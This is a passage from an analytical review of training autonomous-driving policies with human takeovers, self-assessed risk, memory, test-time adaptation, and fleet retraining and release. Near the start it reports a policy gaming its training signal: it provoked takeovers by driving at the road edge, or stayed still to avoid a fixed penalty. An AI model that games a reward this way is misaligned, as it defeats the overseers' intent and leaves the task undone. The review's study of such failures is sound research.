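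The formula does not account for the length of the arrows. If the policy brakes lightly behind the van and the human brakes as hard as possible, both arrows point the same way, so the penalty is 0 even though light braking would have caused a crash. Other parts of the training still favour the human's action.

HAIM-DRL uses the same penalty and adds another for disrupting the traffic behind. When Huang and colleagues removed the takeover penalty, the policy learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, which reliably brought a takeover and the human's highly valued actions. Without a human, that policy reached its destination in only 2% of test drives. With a fixed penalty of 1 per takeover instead of the cosine formula, the policy learned to stay at its starting point and also scored 2%. Huang and colleagues suspect that badly timed takeovers contributed to this. They ran each variant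 only once, but both failures make sense, because a policy can gain by provoking takeovers when there is no penalty, and never moving is the surest way to avoid a fixed penalty.

### Forty people in a driving simulator

The largest human experiment in this section still used a reward signal. In *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) recruited 40 people to guide a policy in a driving simulator. The policy controlled only the steering and had to overtake several vehicles on a two-lane road while pedestrians crossed. A participant took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees and gave it back by holding the wheel still for 0.2 seconds.

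Their method, Hug-DRL, trains the policy to earn reward and also to imitate the human during takeovers. The weight on imitation depends on how much higher the value network rates the human's action than the policy's. If the human's action is rated 0.5 higher, the weight is e^0.5 − 1, or about 0.65. If it is rated lower, the weight is 0 and the policy is not trained to imitate it. The weight also shrinks as training goes on. In the journal version, *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) argue that this weighting reduces how skilled the human needs to be. But the value network used to calculate the weight is barely trained early on.

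Ten licensed drivers guided Hug-DRL and two simpler methods. By the end of training, Hug-DRL's reward was 31.9% higher than that of unaided reinforcement learning. In five new scenarios, Hug-DRL completed every test drive. Unaided reinforcement learning and a version of DAgger each completed 84.6%, while the two simpler methods completed 76.9% and 65.3%. These percentages are all consistent with a total of 26 test drives, so a single drive accounts for nearly four percentage points. Even so, human guidance alone was clearly not enough to improve on unaided reinforcement learning. One of the simpler methods used the human's actions only to train the value network, and the other imitated them with a fixed weight. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the human actions were poor and disrupted training.

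Another test resembled how a developer might fine-tune a policy that can already drive. Fifteen other people guided a trained policy for ten drives, and it then continued for 20 drives without them. During the guided drives, the average reward was between 1.02 and 1.06 for all three methods. Afterwards it was 0.92 with Hug-DRL, 0.76 with the fixed imitation weight and 0.19 when the takeovers had trained only the value network. With that last method, the value network had learned that the human's actions were good, but the policy network stayed close to its old behaviour. The apparent improvement while someone is correcting a policy can therefore disappear soon after they stop.

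Wu and colleagues also report that their method needs no particular skill from the human. Participants who had practised for half an hour produced an average reward of −0.21, and those with no practice produced −0.48, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). This result supports the claim only weakly. Each group had only ten people, and if the standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 measure variation between participants, a gap of 0.27 should have been significant.

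The participants found intermittent supervision less tiring. They watched 30 of every 100 drives and had their screens switched off for the rest, and the policy reached about the same reward as under continuous supervision. This is an efficient use of people in a simulator, but on a road it would have left the other 70 drives without human protection.

### Fewer steps and fewer collisions

Huang and colleagues tested HAIM-DRL in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates varied roads with traffic and obstacles. One experienced driver supervised with hands on the wheel. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same simulator in *From Learning to Mastery* to test H-DSAC, a version of PVP whose value network predicts a range of possible values instead of a single number. The table compares the two methods with unaided reinforcement learning and with their closest predecessors. The collision rates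 come from dividing each study's totals.

| Study | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by a human | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Unaided (SAC, collisions penalised) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,780 | 2.8 | 83% |
| Huang and colleagues | Unaided "safe" version (SAC-Lag) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,980 | 2.0 | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues | HACO | 30,000 | 8,369 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
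| Huang and colleagues | HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 7,759 | 30 | 1.0 | 85% |
| Li and colleagues | Unaided (DSAC) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| Li and colleagues | PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.7 | 80% |
| Li and colleagues | H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.6 | 83% |

HAIM-DRL trained in about 65 minutes with a human, while unaided methods took roughly 42 hours. It reached a similar success rate with 3% of the steps, and its results varied less between runs. At least in these tests, human help mainly made learning faster, and the final policy was only slightly more successful than the best unaided one.

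Huang and colleagues describe the reduction in collisions as two orders of magnitude. HAIM-DRL had about 66 times fewer collisions than SAC-Lag, but mostly because it trained for 33 times fewer steps. Its collision rate per step was only half as high. The human lowered the rate more in H-DSAC, to about a twelfth of DSAC's. These rate comparisons probably understate the human's protective effect, since the unaided averages include many late steps when the policy had already learned to drive. Counting only the first 30,000 or 50,000 steps of each unaided run would be fairer.

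Thirty collisions in 65 minutes is still about one every two minutes, even with an experienced driver's hands on the wheel. Some of these collisions may be due to the difficulty of the simulator. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a human driving the whole time had 23 collisions in 50,000 steps, so supervised training produced only about 40% more. Both studies count only collisions with vehicles and obstacles, not running off the road.

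None of the trained policies was shown to outperform its human teacher overall. In Huang and colleagues' study, the human driver reached the destination on every drive, with 0.03 collisions per drive, while HAIM-DRL reached it on 85% of drives, with 0.76 collisions per drive. H-DSAC had slightly fewer collisions per drive than its human demonstrator, 0.31 against 0.39, but it completed 83% of drives, compared with the human's 97%. This is partly because these methods removed the reward. They treat the human's action as the best one by definition, so the policy gets no credit for finding a better one. Hug-DRL kept its reward, so it could in principle surpass its human guides, but Wu and colleagues compared it with other algorithms and not with the participants' own driving.

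The comparison with imitation is harder to interpret. Behaviour cloning reached 1% success in one study and 0% in the other, each time with about 50,000 recorded steps. HG-DAgger reached 4% in one and 30% in the other, though Kelly and colleagues had found that it worked well in their own, much simpler test. The two later studies used different sets of roads, but the large gap between their HG-DAgger results suggests that these rival methods' results depend a lot on how researchers set them up.

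Performance also fell in a different simulator, CARLA. HAIM-DRL trained for 8,000 steps in one town and completed 38% of drives in another. A standard method without human help completed 35% after 500,000 steps. Human supervision again greatly reduced the training needed, but neither policy was close to usable.

### Robots in a corridor and a vehicle on campus

Peng and colleagues moved PVP from the simulator to a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot. A person with a joystick could override the robot at any moment. Each task took 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process finished within 15 minutes.

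In a 20-metre corridor, the policy learned from colour and depth images to avoid obstacles and people. Peng and colleagues then ran 20 trials of each test. The robot got past a walking person in 90% of trials and stopped correctly for someone who stepped out suddenly in all of them. Behaviour cloning with a similar amount of human data succeeded in 45% and 60% of trials, respectively. The cloned policy often got stuck, for example when facing a wall. In a second task, in an empty car park, both robots learned to follow a walking person. The four-legged robot kept up with sharp turns in every trial, although the person had made none during training. The cloned policy failed every time.

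This result is more convincing than Peng and colleagues' own simulated driving test because it comes from real robots learning from real people. In the simulation, a trained policy with a success rate of about 80% replaced the human and took over whenever the learner's action was improbable under that policy. Like the rule-based expert in the SafeDAgger test, it did not model human fatigue or reaction time. The robot's 10% failure rate near a walking person would still be unacceptable in a car.

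H-DSAC's vehicle experiment came closer to ordinary driving. Li and colleagues trained an automated vehicle from scratch on one fixed route along campus roads at Tianjin University, in real traffic with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. An operator could take over with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button. The policy received the vehicle's position in the lane, 240 distances to nearby obstacles, the next 30 points on the route and instructions such as "turn left", so it did not have to interpret raw images.

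Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, which is 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report about two. For the first 10,000 steps the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the operator took over often. Takeovers became rarer until about step 50,000, when they jumped because more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles made the task harder. They had fallen again by step 60,000. From around step 80,000, the vehicle completed the route without a takeover. It then drove a second route it had not trained on, passing a stationary vehicle and getting through a busy junction.

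This is impressive evidence that a vehicle can learn basic driving in traffic within an afternoon, but much weaker evidence that such training is safe. Li and colleagues describe the safety costs as low, but for the campus they report the rate of takeovers and no count of collisions or near misses. They also don't say how many operators there were, and they didn't repeat the run. With a very good operator, the policy could have made many dangerous choices in its first hour without causing a crash.

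### What the human cannot catch

Huang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the chance of failure during training, assuming that the human rarely misses an unsafe action and rarely does anything unsafe after taking over. If either assumption is wrong, the limit offers little protection. Suppose a beginner policy takes ten steps per second and picks an unsafe action once in 100 steps. If the human misses only 1% of these actions, one still gets through about every 17 minutes. A later section discusses whether people can stay that alert for hours.

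Reaction time also limits what a human supervisor can prevent. Wu and colleagues note that some earlier methods slowed down the simulation to give people time to respond, which is impossible on a road. If the policy swerves towards the van from only a few metres away, the human may be too late however attentive they are. A supervised policy therefore needs some outer limit on what it can try, such as a low speed, an empty lane or a private road like the one Wayve used.

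Slow reactions also make the learning signal less accurate. The policy chooses ten actions in one second, so if the human takes over a second after a mistake, the −1 is attached to a later action and the mistake itself isn't labeled as bad. The method treats the mistake as an action the human accepted until temporal-difference learning carries the penalty back to it. With a discount factor of 0.9, only about 35% of the penalty remains after ten steps, though a factor closer to 1 preserves more.

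Every vehicle in these experiments also needed its own human supervisor while it explored. That is practical for a seven-minute robot task or an afternoon on campus. Developers who train in simulation, including by self-play, can run many cars at once with nobody watching, whereas each extra hour of supervised practice on the road takes an hour of someone's time. As the policy improves, the supervisor spends more of that time watching it make no mistakes. The remaining mistakes are the rare ones, and Saunders and colleagues' calculation applies fully to them.

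## Driving systems that ask for help or improve themselves

Several research groups want to reduce the need for constant supervision by having the driving system judge when its own driving is going wrong. Some would have it ask for help only when it is in difficulty, and others would have it improve without any human correction.

### The case for relying less on people

The most practical argument for systems that ask for help or improve themselves is the labour that human supervision requires. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes human correction of deployed systems as labour-intensive, difficult to scale and hard to standardise. Paying one person to watch each car is feasible for ten test cars but not for a fleet of 100,000.

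Rare events also continue to occur after training ends. A policy with fixed parameters will probably mishandle the same unusual roadworks every time it encounters them until the developer releases a new version.

*EvoAD* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison with human drivers, who keep improving for years after their driving test. They remember close calls, think about what they should have done and drive differently the next time, all without an instructor. The comparison holds only if the driver can tell a close call from a harmless moment. Someone who clips a van's mirror without noticing learns nothing from it. A system that improves on its own therefore needs a reliable way to judge its driving, and the proposals differ mainly in where that judgment comes from.

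Many of these systems are called "self-evolving", a label that covers very different things. *A Survey on Self-Evolving Autonomous Driving* (2023) defines self-evolution as a system's ability to evolve autonomously towards better performance. It focuses mainly on the data closed loop, in which recordings from vehicles are used to develop the next version. This definition could include both a fleet that its developer retrains every month and a car that changes its own parameters during a journey. The survey found that driving algorithms still lacked self-evolving mechanisms and that the data platforms were not yet mature enough to supply them.

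### SAGE: handing over when the predicted risk is too high

Hu and colleagues propose SAGE (self-aware guided exploration), which keeps a teacher but uses it selectively. As in SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, the system itself decides when to hand over to the teacher. SAGE bases this decision on a world model, a set of neural networks that predict what will happen next if the car takes a given action.

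Each network predicts the next situation and the chance of a safety violation, such as a collision, and also gives a standard deviation that expresses how unsure it is. SAGE averages these predictions over the networks and combines them into a number that Hu and colleagues call fear:

F = βc + (1 − β)σ

Here c is the predicted probability of a violation, σ is the average uncertainty on a comparable scale, and β, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. SAGE can also run the world model several steps ahead to account for dangers before they become acute.

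The teacher takes over when F exceeds a threshold τ, which falls as the situation becomes less familiar. SAGE measures novelty by how far the world model's last prediction was from what then happened. Hu and colleagues call this error curiosity. They scale it to a number ρ between 0 and 1, using a running average of recent errors, and set the threshold between a maximum and a minimum:

τ = τ_max − ρ(τ_max − τ_min)

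Suppose the car is approaching the parked van with β = 0.5, c = 0.3 and σ = 0.5. Fear is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. Let the threshold range from 0.2 to 0.6. If the street is fairly familiar and ρ = 0.25, the threshold is 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the car drives on. If the scene is stranger and ρ = 0.75, the threshold is 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the car hands over. The predicted risk is the same in both cases. (The numbers only illustrate the rule. No real car should drive on with a 30% chance of a violation.)

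Once the teacher takes control, it keeps control for a short period to prevent rapid switching back and forth. SAGE records what the teacher did and what the policy would have done, then updates the policy in two ways. One is imitation, weighted by how much better the value network rates the teacher's action than the policy's, as in Hug-DRL. Unlike Hug-DRL, SAGE still gives some weight to a teacher's action that is rated below the policy's. The weight is 1 if the two ratings are equal and 0.37 if the teacher's is one unit lower.

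The other is reinforcement learning with a limit on average fear. When the average rises above the limit, the penalty for fear grows, and when it falls below, the penalty shrinks and the policy can drive more boldly. Hu and colleagues intend this to reduce regressions during updates. However, the average can stay low even when fear is high at a single step. A policy with a fear of 0.1 on 99 steps and 0.9 on the hundredth has an average of only 0.108. Hu and colleagues also add a separate penalty for actual violations. Under their assumptions, it is large enough that a drive ending in a violation always scores worse than a safe one.

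### Four tests with a well-prepared teacher

In the first experiment, a simulated car practised one long route for 1,000 episodes and then switched to another, with different road shapes and new vehicles such as fire engines. The policy controlled only acceleration and braking, and the simulator handled lane changes. Two methods without a teacher did clearly worse after the switch, while SAGE lost less and recovered sooner. Fear and takeovers rose after the switch and then declined, as expected if the policy was learning. However, the teacher for the second route was a policy already trained on it. Having such a teacher explains at least part of the result, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of calling the teacher at the right times.

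The second experiment again used a trained policy as the teacher, with 500 short traffic recordings from Waymo, the robotaxi company. Hu and colleagues altered the behaviour of the surrounding vehicles to produce more dangerous encounters, such as sudden cut-ins. SAGE collided in 13.2% of the dangerous versions of 100 scenarios held back for testing, compared with 29.0% for an earlier method that also predicts risk and 43.8% for standard reinforcement learning.

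The third experiment resembles our van example. In the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked truck that has hidden them from view. Standard reinforcement learning still produced collisions after long training, whereas SAGE drove cautiously at first, then responded more steadily and safely. Here the teacher was a policy trained with HG-DAgger on human demonstrations and corrections, so the human effort came earlier, when the teacher was trained.

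In their fourth experiment, Hu and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot indoors at less than half a metre per second. It reached its goal in all 20 trials on each of four obstacle courses. HG-DAgger succeeded in 16 to 20 trials per course. A conventional planner succeeded every time on the two courses with fixed obstacles, but only 8 and 10 times on the two with a moving one. A perfect score over 20 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in seven. Over nine cycles of driving and fine-tuning on one course, the robot also improved on its teacher, as reinforcement learning is meant to allow. When the moving obstacle cut in, the teacher usually stopped abruptly, but the robot learned to go round behind it.

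In the three driving experiments, as in the SafeDAgger test, the teacher was a program that took control immediately. A human teacher would have very little time to take over if a pedestrian appeared from behind a truck.

If the teacher is a policy that already handles the unfamiliar route, the developer could let it drive from the start. SAGE makes more sense when the teacher is expensive, such as a person, or safe but clumsy, such as a controller that always stops.

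### Asking for help with a mathematical guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when a system that asks for help could be provably safe. Most online learning theory lets a system try everything, on the assumption that good performance later can make up for any mistake, which is not true of a crash.

Their model therefore multiplies the chances of avoiding a catastrophe at each decision instead of adding up rewards. If every decision carries a crash risk of one in 10,000, the average decision looks excellent, but the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a crash is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%. At ten decisions per second, 10,000 decisions take less than 17 minutes of driving.

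At each decision, the system can act or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Plaut and colleagues want the system to do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. They first prove that, in general, this is impossible. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small groups and makes the safe action in each group unrelated to the safe action in the next. A system that rarely asks never asks about most groups, so it has to guess in them, and a fixed share of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, but the risks accumulate until a catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

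A guarantee is possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm gives each policy in the set a weight. At random moments it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. At other moments it picks a policy according to the weights, then looks for the most similar past situation in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is about to take. If that situation is too different, it asks. To pass this parked van on the left without asking, the system therefore needs a similar case in which the mentor passed on the left, not just experience with many parked vans.

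Plaut and colleagues prove that as the number of decisions grows, the system's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. The weights limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the similarity check limits how serious each one can be.

The similarity check depends on an assumption called local generalisation, which is that an action the mentor takes in one situation would be nearly as safe in any similar situation. The loss of safety can be at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The mentor must also be almost always safe, because the guarantee only compares the system with the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that where no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application. Their model also assumes that the mentor answers instantly.

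The guarantee is also very weak for complicated inputs. If n numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of decisions that need the mentor shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million decisions, or about 28 hours of driving, this factor is 0.25 when n = 2. SAGE's first experiment described the traffic with 29 numbers, which raises the factor to 0.89, so the bound allows the system to ask for help on almost every decision. Real performance may be much better than the bound, and a more compact description of the traffic would help, but the theorem guarantees neither.

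A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the result to systems whose actions change what they encounter next, as a car's do. The system must also earn reward, such as progress along a route, and never gets a restart. The paper shows that the system needs outside help, because an untried action might lead to lasting success or lasting disaster, and a learner on its own can only find out by trying it. With a mentor, the system's average shortfall per decision and its rate of asking both approach zero. This bound, too, becomes very weak as n grows.

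The theory supports SAGE's basic idea of asking for help in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't cover SAGE itself, because situations with similar fear readings may call for different actions.

### Memory and reflection with a fixed policy

Other proposed systems store past experience and consult it before acting, without a teacher or any change to the policy's parameters. Two forerunners, DiLu (2023) and LeapAD (2024), used language models to retrieve past cases and reflect on failures. Yang, Zhang and colleagues object that earlier systems typically store text or general descriptions and rarely record what happened after the planner's own decisions. Their system, EvoAD, stores a numerical representation of the scene viewed from above, which preserves the positions of the road and the vehicles.

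EvoAD works in repeated rounds:

1. The base planner, whose parameters stay fixed, proposes 256 paths.
2. A filter removes clearly unsafe paths. A world model predicts how the scene would develop after each of the others, and an evaluator ranks them.
3. The car follows the highest-ranked path and receives a score for the result. EvoAD stores the scene, the path, the score and the predicted future.
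4. In the next round, EvoAD retrieves the stored cases most like the current scene. Another network makes a small correction to the earlier path, aimed at its weakness, such as too little progress. The corrected path then competes with the planner's own proposals.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested EvoAD on more than 10,000 scenes from NAVSIM, the benchmark in which other traffic doesn't react to the policy's plan. NAVSIM's main score, out of 100, combines safety, progress and comfort. The table also gives three of the score's components.

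| | Main score | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner | 88.3 | 98.5 | 96.8 | 81.9 |
| EvoAD, round 1 | 90.6 | 99.2 | 96.4 | 85.7 |
| EvoAD, round 2 | 92.6 | 99.3 | 97.8 | 88.3 |
| EvoAD, round 5 | 93.4 | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.4 |

Better ranking of the planner's own paths produces nearly half of the total gain in round 1, before EvoAD has any experience. After that, the collision component barely changes, and the gains come mostly from making more progress and staying on the drivable area.

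A more serious problem is that in later rounds the system plans the same test scenes again, with the benchmark's own score as feedback, whereas a car on the road gets only one attempt. In one example, a narrow street with cars parked on the right, the plan's score rises from 0 to 100 over the rounds.

Drawing on memories from other recordings is closer to how a driver uses experience. As the store of memories grew to 18,000 cases, the second-round score rose from 92.09 to 92.44. The lessons transfer between scenes, but the extra experience added only about a third of a point. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder set in which other traffic reacts. The score there rose from 31.3 in the first round to 41.4 in the eleventh, a larger gain but from a much lower starting point.

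Outside a benchmark, the score would need another source. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest takeovers, sudden changes in acceleration and deviation from the lane. Using takeovers again requires a human supervisor. The other two can be measured without a person, but a car that passes smoothly within a few centimetres of a cyclist would do well on both.

### Changing the policy without a teacher

Test-time training changes the policy's parameters during the drive, using only the incoming sensor data. This is on-vehicle learning in the strict sense for as long as the changes last. Much of the earlier work was on image classifiers, where a common method is to make the network more confident in its answers. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) credits *Centaur* (2025) with bringing the approach to end-to-end driving.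 *Centaur* groups the candidate paths by direction and trains the policy to be less divided between the groups, so a policy undecided between steering left and going straight moves towards one of them.

Methods that update a network to make it more confident can also make it less accurate. Suppose that in fog the network gives a probability of q = 0.4 that a shape beside the van is a pedestrian. These methods measure uncertainty by entropy, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), which is 0.67 at q = 0.4 and 0.33 at both q = 0.1 and q = 0.9. From q = 0.4, a small update that lowers the entropy moves q towards 0. If the shape is a pedestrian, the update makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

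Fang and colleagues recognise this danger, and their method, P²-TTA, adds a second signal. It compares the car's current position with the position the policy had predicted a moment earlier. An update survives only if the new parameters would have predicted the position better. The method changes about one parameter in 10,000 and limits how far each can move from a running average of its recent values. (The abstract gives the share as 0.11%, but the paper's own counts come to about 0.01%.)

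Across six driving models, P²-TTA reversed on average 36% of the increase in path error and 30% of the increase in collisions caused by severe random noise in the camera images. For one of the models, UniAD, noise raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. That is a useful gain for an update that takes about 20 milliseconds on average, but the collision rate was still two and a half times the rate with clean images.

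These tests used recorded drives, in which the original driver determined the car's position. The update therefore pulled the policy towards what that driver had done, so the method did have a teacher. On a real road, the policy's own steering determines the position. If the policy plans to drift towards the van and the car does so, the prediction was accurate and the position check detects no error.

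Predicting position more accurately does not necessarily make driving safer. When Fang and colleagues removed the confidence signal and kept the position check, UniAD's path error fell but its collision rate rose slightly. The check also relies on accurate input. When that input had typical errors of four metres in position and ten degrees in heading, adaptation no longer reduced the path error, though collisions still fell.

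Fang and colleagues also ran a small closed-loop test with five driving models on ten simulated routes, again with severe noise. Driving scores rose for all five models. The number of routes with a collision fell for three and stayed at seven and eight out of ten for the other two. Where they tried several configurations, they reported the one with the best driving score after adaptation, so these results probably overstate the improvement somewhat.

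P²-TTA resets the parameters at the end of each recorded scene, whereas lifelong policy learning is meant to keep its improvements. *Beyond Imitation* (2024) describes a policy that learns path tracking, the task of keeping a car on a given path. The policy first imitates recorded driving, which may be imperfect, and then updates itself from its own driving. A filter rejects new experience that is redundant or worse than what the policy has already learned. After learning on a simulated 7 km curved road, the policy tracked the path more accurately and smoothly than the methods it was compared with. It also learned from noisy recordings of real off-road driving.

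Path tracking suits this approach unusually well because a car can measure its distance from a given path without human help. Choosing a safe path past the van is harder to score. *Evolutionary Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by taking safety out of the learned part. Its policy uses reinforcement learning to choose one of three lanes, and the reward depends only on how close the car's speed is to the speed limit. A conventional controller then checks whether the car can make the move within a calculated safety envelope. If not, the controller blocks the move, corrects the car's motion and reports the bad choice back to the policy.

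This arrangement lets the policy learn while the car is driving, with much less risk than free trial and error. Yuan and colleagues tested it only in simulation, and its safety depends on the envelope. The decision system takes in the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. These inputs are a reasonable basis for a lane change on a motorway, but they would not include a pedestrian behind a parked truck.

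### When the judge is wrong

A human supervisor can notice a danger that the driving system has missed. When a system assesses itself, the assessment often relies on the same sensors and similar training data as the driving policy, so both may fail in the same unfamiliar situation. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a scene is very unusual, so that help comes late or when the system doesn't need it.

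Suppose a ladder sticks out of the back of the van, and the networks in SAGE's world model detect only the van. They might predict a violation with a probability of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With β = 0.5, fear is 0.035, far below the lowest threshold in our earlier example, 0.2. The novelty signal doesn't help either, because it measures errors in predictions that have already been tested, and everything happens as the world model predicted until the car reaches the ladder.

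SAGE's measure of uncertainty makes this worse. It averages the uncertainty of each network's own prediction, whereas HG-DAgger measured how much its networks' outputs differed. If SAGE's networks predict different paths for a cyclist, but each prediction has low uncertainty and none includes a collision, fear stays low. Also measuring the differences between predictions would be an easy improvement, though it would not help with the ladder, which all the networks miss.

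Optimisation can also favour options that an evaluator wrongly rates highly, as it did with Saunders and colleagues' classifier in Road Runner. EvoAD's evaluator picks the path it rates highest out of up to 256, so a dangerous path that it overrates has a good chance of being chosen. If 100 of the paths are dangerous and the evaluator independently mistakes one dangerous path in 1,000 for an excellent one, it will make at least one such mistake in about 10% of scenes. In practice the errors would not be independent, since similar paths tend to get similar ratings, but a low error rate per path can still mean a high error rate per decision.

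To measure this weakness before relying on any of these systems, developers could run the judge silently in cars that people already supervise and count how often a person takes over for a good reason while the predicted risk is low. Hu and colleagues show that fear rises before many dangerous moments, but they don't report how often it stayed low before a collision.

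## Retraining away from the road and releasing fixed versions

If a car trains on its own judgment and the judgment is wrong, it may drive worse for weeks before anyone notices. The conservative alternative is to retrain centrally and give every car the same fixed release.

### Why keep every car the same

A test result applies only to the version tested, so it no longer describes a car that has since changed its own parameters. Suppose a developer runs each version through 10,000 simulated situations. A fixed release needs 10,000 runs for the whole fleet, but if 100,000 cars each learn separately, testing them all takes a billion runs, and the developer has to repeat the tests after every change. Crashes also become harder to investigate. Investigators can load a fixed version and replay the event, but for a car that changes itself, they need a copy of its parameters from the moment of the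 crash.

A fleet also encounters far more rare situations than a single vehicle does. If an unusual situation occurs once every million kilometres, a car that covers 15,000 km a year will encounter it about once in 67 years, while a fleet of 100,000 such cars will encounter it about four times a day. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in 2025 that the company's fleet could supply the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. This is Tesla's own figure, and it measures driving time, most of which would give a policy nothing new to learn.

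The price is that every car keeps the same weaknesses until the next version, as a pair of collisions in Phoenix illustrates.

### From a collision to a new version

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. No one was injured. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's path because the two trucks pointed in different directions. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January, 32 days after the collisions. It described the fix only as a software update, which may or may not have involved retraining a network.

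On-vehicle learning would not have saved the second car, because that car had never encountered the truck before. A warning from the first car might have saved it, but that would require a message between the cars, not learning.

A car produces far too much video to send everything, and most useful events are harder to detect than a collision. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers that made customers' cars save and upload a short clip, for example when camera and radar readings differed or when a detected object flickered in and out. Tesla was training a network to measure the distance and speed of other vehicles from camera images alone. It ran each new version silently in customers' cars, which it calls shadow mode, then collected more clips of the kinds of situations where the network failed and retrained it. After seven rounds, Tesla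 had a million ten-second videos by Karpathy's count.

Many such triggers fire only when two signals disagree. If every network misses a ladder on the back of a van, none of those triggers fires, and the developer finds out only after a takeover or a crash.

Waymo's driverless cars have no driver to take over, so the company needs another way to find poor driving. In *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo describes a model called the Critic that searches recorded trips for examples. Waymo then generates better alternatives to what the car did, trains the policy on them and tests the new policy in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. This is efficient, but the Critic can miss the same danger both in the recorded trips and in simulation.

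Labelling is easier after the event than during it. In Phoenix, the software had to predict where the pickup would go. A recording also contains the next few seconds, so a program can label the earlier images with the path the pickup took. Karpathy described using this hindsight together with networks too large to run in a car. A car that learns while driving could also use hindsight, but it would not have the larger networks or a person to check doubtful cases.

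In hindsight, the developer knows what the pickup did. To determine what the robotaxi should have done, the developer still needs either an alternative from a model, as at Waymo, or a human's action during a takeover, which may be late or clumsy.

One clip has little effect on a network that trains on a million others, so engineers can search the fleet's recordings for similar cases, such as other vehicles that move in a direction they aren't facing, and give these extra weight in training. If the weight is too high, the policy may start to predict strange movements from ordinary parked trucks.

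The retrained policy therefore has to pass more than a replay of the original event. A sensible test varies the angle and speed of the pickup, then runs the policy through a large collection of older situations to check for regressions. If the collection never changes, developers will overfit the policy to it. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport body, warns of this and recommends that public authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

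Companies usually release new versions in stages. Tesla began sending version 15 of its supervised driving system to members of an early-access programme in November 2026, with a wide release planned for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reprints the company's notes, in which Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". The notes give no baseline, distance driven or definition of "critical", so outsiders can't check the claim. Version 15 also relaxes driver monitoring for people who choose the faster driving profiles. If those drivers pay less attention, they could take over less often even if the car drives no better.

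The notes also show that cars running the same fixed release can behave differently. If a driver twice cancels the automatic slowdown at the same speed camera, the car saves the location and stops slowing down there, while another car with the same version may still slow down. The car also uses its owner's parking history to choose a parking spot. As Tesla describes them, these features store facts about places and don't retrain the network.

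After release, the developer has to notice new failures, preferably before they cause crashes. The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on recordings containing 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the distance to the vehicle in front separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. These signs are useful for choosing which clips to examine first, but crashes are so rare, and overlap so much with normal driving on these measures, that most alarms would come from harmless driving.

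### Practising in simulation

Fleet recordings of the old policy can't show how traffic would have responded to the retrained one, so developers let the retrained policy drive in simulation, where its mistakes harm no one. The Nvidia-led survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* classifies methods for this closed-loop training by three choices.

Developers can let the policy drive and make its own mistakes during training, or they can alter a human's recorded path, as DAVE-2 did with shifted cameras. Altering recordings takes less work, but developers have to guess which mistakes the policy will make. The camera image that follows each action can come from a real road, a conventional simulator or a generative model that has learned to predict video. Training can teach the policy to imitate an expert, maximise a reward, or do both.

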